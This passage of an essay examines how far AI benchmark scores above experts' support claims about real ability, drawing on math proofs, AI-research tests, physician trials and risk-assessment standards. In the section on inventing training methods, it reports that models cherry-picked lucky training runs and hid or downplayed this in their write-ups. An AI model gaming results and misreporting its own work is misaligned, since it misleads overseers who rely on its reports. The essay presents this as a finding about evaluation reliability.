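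In 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had not. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) lists several examples from earlier that year. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, which Alpöge and Anthropic's internal Claude models proved in November.

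These results rule out memorisation and the elimination of wrong answers as explanations for high scores in mathematics, because nobody had written the proofs before and an open conjecture has no answer options. Wide reading and a huge number of attempts may well have helped, but a proof is equally good however many attempts it took. Adamczewski and Bloom warn, however, that it can be hard to judge how much of a solution was already in the literature. That could matter for an obscure problem, but hardly for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had studied for more than 150 years.

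It is less clear how well FrontierMath predicted any of this. The first famous results came months before Tier 4 was saturated, and when OpenAI announced the 98% score, it mentioned that the model had already helped solve open problems. Tier 4 scores had been rising, so they may still have been a useful warning. But an OpenAI model scored the 98%, while Anthropic's models and a mathematician who worked with them proved the Riemann hypothesis. That proof partly reflects what an expert can achieve with AI, so it can't show what a given Tier 4 score implies about a model working alone.

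Announced proofs also don't show how often a model succeeds, because companies publish successes and rarely mention failures. Adamczewski and Bloom credit this point to the mathematician Terence Tao and add that the cost and the amount of human guidance are often unknown. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and this time, unusually, a figure for the number of attempts was also available. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions, about 234, were therefore about 6% of the problems it tried.

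Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. For 42% of the problems, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

Adamczewski and Bloom built their benchmark to measure the success rate under fixed conditions. Bloom chose 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, picking them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human guidance and for no more than $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

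A third test, First Proof (2026), is of intermediate difficulty. It gave five AI systems ten research mathematics problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human input, and 30 experts graded the anonymised solutions. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system built on the same model, answered nine correctly for $1,888.

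| Test | What the model must produce | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Answers to research-level problems that have known answers | 98% |
| First Proof, third batch | Proofs for problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages | 7 of 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Proofs or disproofs of open conjectures, checked in Lean | 3% |

Mathematicians had solved none of the 68 problems, and few would expect to settle even one for $300, so the 3% is not a sign of weakness compared with people. But the three results do show that a score of 98% is little help in predicting the success rate on harder problems. Someone who knew only the Tier 4 score could reasonably have guessed 1% or 30% for the Erdős problems.

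First Proof also compares models, which is necessary for judging whether scores predict performance. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. One of the five systems in First Proof used the open-weight model Kimi K3, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. Reviewers found it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025, which was then ten months old. This is thin evidence, since it comes from one open-weight system and ten problems, but it suggests that general benchmark scores had understated the gap in research mathematics.

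The reviewers graded citations and exposition, two parts of a mathematician's work that Tier 4 scores can't predict because the benchmark checks only final answers. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. ProofCouncil got nine answers right, but a third of its solutions received negative average marks for exposition.

### Inventing and improving training methods

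Models might have similar success in AI research, because they know its literature well and can run their own experiments. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the first results. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper describing this method. Each had to beat a strong existing method with 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs) and no internet access.

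GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain when the two were compared after similar amounts of time, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. A generous reading would give Sol 35%, but its method made training much slower. Even the smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

The models also exaggerated their results. Both repeated nearly identical training runs, kept the ones that scored highest by chance, and acknowledged in their working notes that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Anyone who judged these models by their reports would have overestimated them, so the reliability of criterion evidence depends on how well it has been checked.

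Epoch AI compared the models against a method that had worked well enough to publish. Most human researchers who tried to invent a training method in a limited time would also fall short of it. The two models' failure to match one successful paper therefore doesn't show that they are worse than a typical researcher. Newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still didn't fully match its results, which suggests that a lack of ideas was only part of the difficulty.

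*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a much more favourable result on a narrower task. The test was designed to measure experimental research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It has eight unpublished problems, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model. The model under test only proposes and interprets experiments, and a separate AI writes the code, so programming skill doesn't determine the result.

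Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline. The experts worked with the same coding AI and had the same limit of 40 hours on one GPU. To compare a model with them, the researchers pick a score that both reached and calculate

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours

If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, and the experts' runs cost $9,123. The baseline was hard to beat because it used the best of several people's attempts, while the model's figure averaged six runs per problem.

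Opus 5.5 is not one of the two models in Epoch AI's experiment, so part of the difference may be due to progress in the models. Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven problems it attempted, but the interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so the model may have been no better than the experts.

The tasks differ too. TasteVal rewards improvement on a fixed problem and doesn't require a new idea. An AI judge classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a truly new component. It also put all the experts' submissions in the less original categories; 72% combined existing techniques and 8% changed one substantially. A model could therefore beat these experts without the inventiveness that Epoch AI was looking for.

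Both studies found that models handled random variation badly. In TasteVal, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results changed from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. This is a serious weakness in a field where many improvements are small, and the overall score did not show it.

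TasteVal provides some of the cross-model evidence that the mathematics results mostly lack. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each leading model's multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The two rose closely together. Starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the multiplier doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, compared with every 15.7 points before.

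A 10-point gain on the index therefore went with a multiplier about 1.6 times as high under the old relationship (2^(10/15.7)) and 4.5 times as high under the new one (2^(10/4.6)). A forecaster relying on the older models would have correctly expected more progress from higher scores but badly underestimated how much. The close fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any two measures that improve over time will appear related.

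### Doctors who work with a model

The first well-known test of AI assistance in medicine found almost no benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 physicians in late 2023 and randomly assigned half to use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases that had never been public. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which physicians had GPT-4.

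Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, and its adjusted lead over the physicians without it was 16 points (interval 2 to 30). Physicians who were given GPT-4 therefore gained little or none of that advantage.

Inexperience with the tool may be part of the reason. Of the 25 physicians who had GPT-4, 16 had previously used it less than once a month or never, whereas the researchers had refined the instructions they gave the model when it worked alone. But the trial was too small to show whether frequent users benefited more. Frequent users scored an estimated 5 points higher with the model, with an interval from −7 to 16.

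Later trials found larger benefits. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight comparisons between physicians and AI from 2024 to 2026. Three of them, including Goh and colleagues' first trial, also tested physicians who had the AI's help. The second trial in the table supplied the low physician score in Brodeur and colleagues' management experiment. The last column shows the improvement physicians gained from the AI, divided by the AI's lead over them.

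| Trial | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues 2024, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh and colleagues 2025, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff and colleagues 2025, lists of diagnoses | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

These shares are imprecise. In the 2024 trial, the interval for the benefit of assistance runs from a loss to a gain of half the AI's lead. Still, two trials with GPT-4 produced very different shares, so the model's solo score was a poor guide to how much it would help. Physicians with AI did not outscore the AI alone in any of the three trials. Margondai and colleagues report the same tendency in their review of research on human–AI collaboration, although most of the experiments in the largest synthesis they cover used simpler systems than today's language models.

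Three more recent trials also tested the AI without a physician's help, but in conversation instead of on written cases. Actors played patients and consulted either a primary care physician or a Google system by text chat. In 2025 Tu and colleagues found that the AI put the right diagnosis first in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for physicians. In 2026 Saab and colleagues added skin photographs, heart tracings and documents, and the AI named the right diagnosis among its first three in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for physicians. Liévin and colleagues tested care over several visits and found that the AI's first management plan was appropriate in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for physicians.

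A consultation with an actor is closer to practice than a written case, because the AI has to decide what to ask. But the physicians weren't used to text chat and couldn't examine anyone through it. The comment therefore concludes that these studies don't establish that AI is safe or effective in real care. None of the eight measured what happened to patients after a doctor acted on an AI's advice.

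Research in working clinics covers a narrower kind of AI than language models, which helps doctors find growths during colonoscopies. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 randomised trial in ordinary practice that found no improvement in detection. In a 2025 observational study, experienced doctors' detection rate in procedures *without* AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics started using AI. The doctors may have lost some skill, but the study covered only 19 of them, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. These studies illustrate how AI in a clinic could affect doctors in ways that no test of the AI would reveal.

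### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory work depends even more on the skill of the person doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), by Hong and colleagues, reported a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and it can't show what later models would do. It also doesn't show that the models lacked the relevant knowledge, because the trial measured only what novices accomplished with help.

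### Why the results differ

The successes and failures involve different models, fields and kinds of work, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. A few experiments are more informative because they changed one condition at a time.

A model's performance may depend on whether it can check its answers. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four TasteVal problems in which the model received no scores for its attempts and no description of how they would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had scores available when they worked, so the lower figures can't show whether models would do worse than experts who also had no scores.

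Models have done well elsewhere when they had a score to guide them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception, with success measured on public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly contrasts agents' ability on verifiable tasks with their lack of creativity and judgement in open-ended research.

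Being able to check an answer is not enough, though. A reliable check lets a model discard bad attempts, but the model still has to produce a good one. Lean can check a proof of any Erdős conjecture in the benchmark, yet the best model proved or disproved only two. In Epoch AI's experiment, the models had a score to guide them and used it to select lucky runs.

How closely the work resembles the test also seems to matter. NOHARM, a medical benchmark described in the *Nature Medicine* comment, uses 100 real cases in which primary care doctors consulted specialists. Language models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Across 31 models, scores on existing AI and medical knowledge benchmarks correlated only moderately with the safety of the recommendations, leaving much of the variation in safety unexplained.

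Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on office work that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. The work at Epoch AI also differed from most benchmarks in requiring models to find the relevant context and use various tools.

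A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees. The tasks and standards are one organisation's, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model with the highest benchmark scores can take over a job.

Goh and colleagues' first trial comes closest to isolating the effect of having a person use the model instead of running it alone, because the same model worked on the same six cases with and without physicians. The laboratory trial couldn't include that comparison because a language model can't do the physical work itself.

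People may benefit more when they can see whether a suggestion worked. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot had no group without AI, so it shows only that the newer model helped more. Participants could time the program after each change and drop any suggestion that didn't help, whereas a physician in Goh and colleagues' trial who doubted GPT-4's diagnosis had no such way to check it.

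## Which claims a score above the experts can support

Models with very high scores have proved famous conjectures, yet in one trial a model that outscored physicians hardly helped the physicians who used it. How much a score above the experts' shows therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. Some researchers think that only the correctness of the answers matters. Others want to stop using human tests to attribute human traits to AI, or want to require stronger evidence for stronger claims.

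### Judging a model by its answers

The simplest view is that if a model's answers are right, it doesn't matter how the model found them. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach in "Levels of AGI", their proposal for defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people across most mental tasks. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critical study of how researchers discuss AGI, they defined it by "capabilities rather than processes" because people have little insight into how AI systems work. They acknowledged that better interpretability research might change this.

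The best argument for judging by answers is that people already judge one another this way. A patient can't inspect a surgeon's reasoning, and a proof that a computer has checked is correct however someone found it. Requiring an expert's method could needlessly exclude good models, such as one that diagnoses rare diseases using more memorized case reports than any doctor could read. The evidence about models' methods is also often poor.

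This argument works when people want the answers themselves, as with a proof, but is weaker when the answers stand in for something else. Lin describes an example from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want. LLaMA2-70B did poorly on most of the tests but beat both people and GPT-4 on a difficult one about faux pas. It strongly tended to say that a character didn't know something, which this test happened to reward. When researchers added scenarios in which the character probably did know, the model failed to adjust.

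The researchers only needed better questions and never had to look inside the model. But to choose better questions, researchers need some idea of how a model might be getting its score. Even someone who cares only about right answers therefore has a reason to study the model's method, because it helps predict where the answers will be wrong.

### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues object to treating a high score on a human test as strong evidence that a model has a human trait, such as intelligence or personality. Psychological test makers try out questions on a sample from a defined population and keep those that relate to the trait as their theory predicts. A score gets its meaning from this work, which didn't include models. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to identify traits that distinguish models in useful ways and build tests for them.

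They also argue that many studies of human traits in models could hardly have produced a negative result. They illustrate a related problem with an imaginary benchmark called IntelliBench, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Its makers say it measures general intelligence, and cite as evidence that models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. But that agreement might only reflect how much computing power went into training each model. And if the other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the agreement is evidence that IntelliBench doesn't either.

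Tests designed for AI would face this problem too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, points out that researchers have established construct validity for few, if any, of them, so a new benchmark may agree with an older one that is invalid. Sühr and colleagues address this by requiring strong correlations with indicators of the human trait whenever a claimed trait has a clear human counterpart. This is sensible, but an AI-specific test of clinical reasoning would then still depend on evidence about people.

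Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by contrast, treats human capabilities as a key reference point. Comparing models with humans also matters in practice, since a hospital deciding whether a doctor or a model should read its scans can't rely on a test that only models take.

Sühr and colleagues' objection to trait claims doesn't apply to plain claims about performance. Saying that GPT-6 Astra answered 96% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly doesn't attribute a human trait to the model. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and that comparing models' performance with people's can be informative.

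However, Sühr and colleagues raise a separate objection that does affect performance claims when they are extended to new questions. They cite Recht and colleagues, who recreated the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks and found that the models kept their ranking but their accuracy changed considerably. Sühr and colleagues conclude that specific accuracy figures are "essentially meaningless". They add that even rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, so a model's lead over people on one task may not hold on another.

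"Essentially meaningless" goes too far. A model that falls from 96% to 85% on a recreated test still scores far above chance, and researchers can give people the recreated test too for comparison. But the warning is a good reason to distrust small leads, such as ChatGPT-5's lead of about eight questions on the Polish cardiology exam.

Sühr and colleagues' main example of harm also has more to do with performance than with traits. They worry that publicity about models passing the bar exam encourages misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases an AI had invented. They give no evidence that the lawyers had relied on the exam results. If the lawyers had, they would have wrongly assumed that a system that answers exam questions correctly also cites real cases. Checking a sample of its citations would have exposed the problem without any theory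 of machine intelligence.

### Asking for more evidence as claims grow

Lin argues that more ambitious claims should require more evidence. The least ambitious case in psychological research is using a model as a tool, for example to classify text. Researchers need to show that the model is accurate, that small changes to the prompt don't alter the results, and that its probabilities are calibrated, so that answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Even this can be hard, and Lin cites studies in which changes as trivial as extra spaces or different punctuation shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

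The claim that a model has theory of mind requires evidence that the construct applies to models and that the test measures it. Using a model in place of human participants also requires its answers to match people's, even when the wording or the task changes. The most ambitious claim, that a model can explain how people think, requires evidence about its internal processes.

Lin's position combines the best parts of the other two. Right answers are most of what matters to someone who only wants text sorted correctly, but Sühr and colleagues' objections apply in full to claims that the model is anxious or intelligent.

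But Lin's scale, which is meant for psychologists, mostly tracks how much a claim says about the model's psychology. "This model can safely decide which emergency patients to send home" says nothing about psychology, so the scale would put it near text classification. It needs far more evidence than a claim about text classification, because real cases differ from test cases and mistakes can kill patients. For decisions about medicine or public safety, listing what each claim assumes is more useful.

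### Kane's approach

In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) set out a way to do this for educational tests. He complained that the literature explained how to collect many kinds of evidence but not which kinds a particular test needed, so researchers could collect whatever was easiest.

Kane's remedy was to write down the whole argument from the score to the conclusion, including its hidden assumptions, and then look for evidence on each assumption. Cook and Hatala describe the four inferences in his later version. Applied to o1-preview's score of 89% on the management cases, they are:

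- Scoring: the rubric gives more points to better plans. Li's objection about long lists concerns this inference.
- Generalisation: the model would do about as well on other written cases of this kind. The experiment used only five.
- Extrapolation: a high score on written cases reflects good management of real patients.
- Decision: this level of performance is a good reason to use the model in a particular way.

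Cook and Hatala list comparisons between experts and novices as evidence for extrapolation. They also warn that evidence strictly applies only to the purpose, setting and group of learners it came from. When a model takes an expert-validated test, the evidence that made people trust the test therefore no longer supports extrapolation, the step where the argument needs it most.

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's method, advises researchers to focus on the most questionable assumptions. Having ten more physicians grade o1-preview's five answers would make the scoring more reliable, but wouldn't show anything about real patients. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends a similar approach for machine learning, in which researchers state exactly what they want to infer from a score and the conditions under which the inference holds. According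 to the paper, even stating the inference can take several attempts.

### A ladder of claims

People often make a much larger claim based on a score without noticing the assumptions they have added. The table separates five claims people might make about a model that outscores experts.

| Claim | Added assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It gives more right answers than experts to questions of this kind | The answer key is sound, the questions are typical, and the experts had a fair chance | New questions from the same source, given to the model and to experts under similar conditions |
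| It has useful knowledge that a user can obtain | The model can answer without listed options, and the user can ask well and recognise a bad answer | Open-ended questions in users' own words, and trials with the intended users |
| It has the practical skill that the test stands for | High scores go with the skill in models, as they do in people | Performance on the work itself, for models with a range of scores |
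| It can replace a specialist | The skill covers the whole job, and the model's mistakes are no more harmful than a specialist's | Trials in the workplace that measure the results |
| It can enable someone to cause a given harm | The model supplies something that this person lacks and can use | Trials in which similar people attempt safe tasks that need the same skills |

GPQA Diamond provides strong evidence for the first claim. With 198 questions, a score of 96% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, far less than the model's lead over the PhD holders OpenAI recruited. But the test can't show how far the model's knowledge extends beyond theirs. Lin compares it to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which stays at its maximum reading and so gives little information about the water's temperature.

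The second claim depends heavily on the user. A chemist who gets a wrong answer about chemistry may notice it. GPQA uses questions that skilled non-specialists couldn't answer even with the internet, so those people would struggle to spot the few answers a model gets wrong. Calibrated probabilities would help them decide which answers to check. The claim also depends on the multiple-choice options, since models' scores on medical questions fell sharply when researchers hid the options.

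The evidence for the third claim differs by field. Computer-checked proofs of open conjectures are direct evidence of mathematical skill. In medicine, *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Alaa and colleagues in which high scores on medical exam benchmarks did not predict performance on real clinical records. Exam questions chosen to catch people's misunderstandings may not catch a model's.

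Testing a model on one case at a time doesn't show whether a second copy would catch the first one's mistakes, which matters if copies replace specialists who check each other's work. Suppose two doctors each miss a diagnosis in 5% of cases and their mistakes are independent. Both will miss it in only 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05), so a second opinion catches 95% of the first doctor's misses. If a hospital replaces both doctors with copies of a model that also misses 5%, the copies may miss the same patients, and the second opinion could catch almost none of the first copy's misses. Doctors' mistakes aren't fully independent either, since some cases are hard for everyone, but a hospital can't assume that two copies of a model will check each other as well as two doctors do.

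The fifth claim doesn't require the fourth. A model that couldn't do a virologist's job might still give a trained person the one piece of advice they were missing. Someone who can't carry out the procedures, though, might get little use from a model even if it has a virologist's knowledge. This may be why help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

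### When good evidence for each step isn't enough

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) shows how an argument for a large claim can fail when the evidence for each step comes from a different study, even if every study is sound.

In one of Reynolds's invented examples, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when it receives the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from an application that searches for legal sources itself. Both results could hold even if a fifth of the lawyers' final memos were seriously wrong. The application might overlook a controlling case, one that the court would have to follow, in 20% of requests. Neither study would reveal this, because the first didn't test searching and the second counted only fabricated citations.

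Companies have similarly advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

A less obvious failure can occur when two studies cover the same systems and the same work. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft contains an error, and Z whether an error remains after a lawyer's review. The chance of a remaining error at a given benchmark score is

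P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

where the sum covers drafts with and without errors. One study may estimate how often systems with a given score produce errors, and another how often lawyers catch errors on average. The formula, however, needs the rate at which lawyers catch errors from systems *with that score*.

Suppose a high-scoring system makes errors in 10 of 100 drafts and a low-scoring system in 30 of 100, and lawyers catch 90% of the errors overall. If they caught 90% from each system, one bad draft would remain from the high-scoring system and three from the low-scoring one. But the high-scoring system's errors may be subtle omissions, and lawyers may catch only 7 of the 10, while the low-scoring system's errors are obvious and they catch 29 of the 30. The overall rate is still 90% (36 of 40), but three bad drafts remain from the high-scoring system and only one from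 the low-scoring system, so the system with the better benchmark score leads to worse final work.

A law firm can sample its own requests and count the errors in the final memos instead of arguing from the benchmark. Reynolds calls this *replacement*. If the results are good, the firm can use the system for those requests without settling whether it has "general legal reasoning". Judging a system by its answers works best in this situation. The evidence is about the firm's own work, though, and the firm would need to update it if it changed the model or took on different cases.

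### How the decision affects the burden of proof

The same evidence can be enough for one decision and too little for another. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and because treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help. It is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment.

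Medical educators take the same view of tests for trainees. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* explains that evidence good enough to pass medical students in a paediatrics placement would not be enough to license paediatric residents to practise independently. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* concludes that the evidence for a checklist on setting up a surgical robot supports its use for feedback during training, but does not yet justify its use for accreditation.

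In both cases, people who want to practise must show competence before they get a licence. It is reasonable to require the same of a model that will make clinical decisions. In a risk assessment, though, waiting for proof that a model has a dangerous ability could mean waiting until someone has used that ability.

A simple calculation makes the difference clearer. Let p be the probability that a model has the ability in question. If a hospital uses the model, patients gain a benefit b if it has the ability and suffer a harm h if it doesn't. Using it is worthwhile on average if

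pb > (1 − p)h, or p > h/(b + h)

If the harm is nine times as large as the benefit, p must be above 90%.

Now suppose that a developer can take a precaution that costs c and prevents an expected loss L if the model has a dangerous ability. The precaution is worthwhile if

pL > c, or p > c/L

If the expected loss is 50 times the cost of the precaution, p only needs to be above 2%. A probability of 30% would then justify the precaution, but it would be far too low for the hospital.

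A high score doesn't justify every precaution. Monitoring requests about dangerous viruses may cost little, whereas refusing all of them would obstruct vaccine research. A precaution that cost 20 times as much would require p to be above 40%. Estimates of L are also often very uncertain, and someone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can make almost any precaution look worthwhile. The hospital's delay would also harm its patients if the model would have helped them.

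### What high and low scores can show about risk

A low score on an easy test can be more informative about risk than a high one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities, including which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" an ability of concern. In its hypothetical example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, because answering the questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the ability, and further testing is needed.

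Suppose the probability that a model has the dangerous ability is 20% before the test. A model with the ability has a 98% chance of passing, and one without it has a 60% chance. Passing raises the probability to only 29%:

(0.20 × 0.98) / (0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 0.29

Failing the test lowers the probability to about 1%. If the threshold for a precaution is 2%, the precaution was already worthwhile before the test. A high score leaves it in place, though a low score could have shown that it was unnecessary. That reassurance depends on serious attempts to get the model's best performance, since a poor prompt or safeguards that make the model refuse may also cause it to fail.

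When models outscore experts on most of the available tests, those tests lose much of their value for risk assessment, because they can no longer show that a new model is safe and don't establish that it is dangerous. Developers then need harder tests or trials with people.

In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks, with ten runs on each. The best score on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test rose more than fourfold over the period, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. Several models also matched or beat experts on the biology questions in GPQA, the biology questions in WMDP (a test of knowledge related to dangerous weapons), and a set of questions about cloning DNA.

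If a model scored "twice as high as experts", the virologists must have scored 50% or less, because nobody can score above 100%. Such low scores make the comparison hard to interpret, because they could mean that the questions were extremely difficult, that they covered specialties outside the virologists' own, or that the answer key was sometimes wrong. Justen suspects errors in other benchmarks in the study, including the biology questions in WMDP and MMLU, because models' scores levelled off well below 100%.

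Justen's results support the claim that the best models of early 2025 answered more of these questions correctly than the experts did, but they don't justify letting o3 run a virology laboratory. They did give developers assessing risk a good reason to investigate further and take inexpensive precautions in the meantime. Hong and colleagues' trial later gave some reassurance about novices, but it can't show how much a model would help someone who already had laboratory training.

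A developer writing a risk report has to combine such evidence into a decision. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample conclusion in which an imaginary company would move its system to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions held. One condition is that the system beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks. The others concern how much it helps novices, how often testers get past its safeguards, how it performs in internal tests of threat scenarios, and what an expert panel concludes. Outscoring the experts counts towards the decision but can't settle it alone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly cautions policymakers against relying only on benchmarks for assurance about a system's safety or capability.

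### What reports should disclose about the human baseline

Every claim that a model outscored the experts also depends on how well the experts were able to show what they knew. STREAM has 28 criteria, which McCaslin and colleagues revised after consulting 23 outside specialists. If a report compares a model with people, it should disclose:

- how many people took part, what qualified them, and how the evaluators recruited them, including any likely bias, such as drawing everyone from one research group
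- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty
- any important difference between the people's test and the model's, such as people answering only questions in their own field or only a subset of the questions
- how much time they had and typically used, what resources they could use, and what motivated them to do well

The information has to appear in the developer's report, even if the test's creators already published it. This would discourage people from mistakenly comparing GPQA Diamond scores with the specialists' 65%.

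A report without a human comparison should explain why. The comparison may have been too expensive or legally difficult, or models may already be so far ahead that it would add little. The report should also offer another reference point, such as a threshold set by an expert panel. A developer may also compare its model with a more capable one, but McCaslin and colleagues warn about relying on this, because a dangerous level of ability can come to look normal if each new model is compared only with other models.

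If virologists scored unfairly low on a test because they were rushed or poorly motivated, a model compared with them will look more dangerous than it is, and its developer may take unnecessary precautions. An unfairly low score from physicians will instead make a model look more competent than it is, and a hospital may use it on patients too soon. A hospital therefore has even more reason than a risk assessor to find out how the experts were tested.

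STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a report can meet every criterion and still describe a badly designed test. To meet its criteria for human baselines, a report also needs only summary statistics, not people's results on each question. Without those results, outside researchers can't check whether the same questions were hard for the model and the experts, or whether the model's lead comes from a few topics that the experts rarely encounter.
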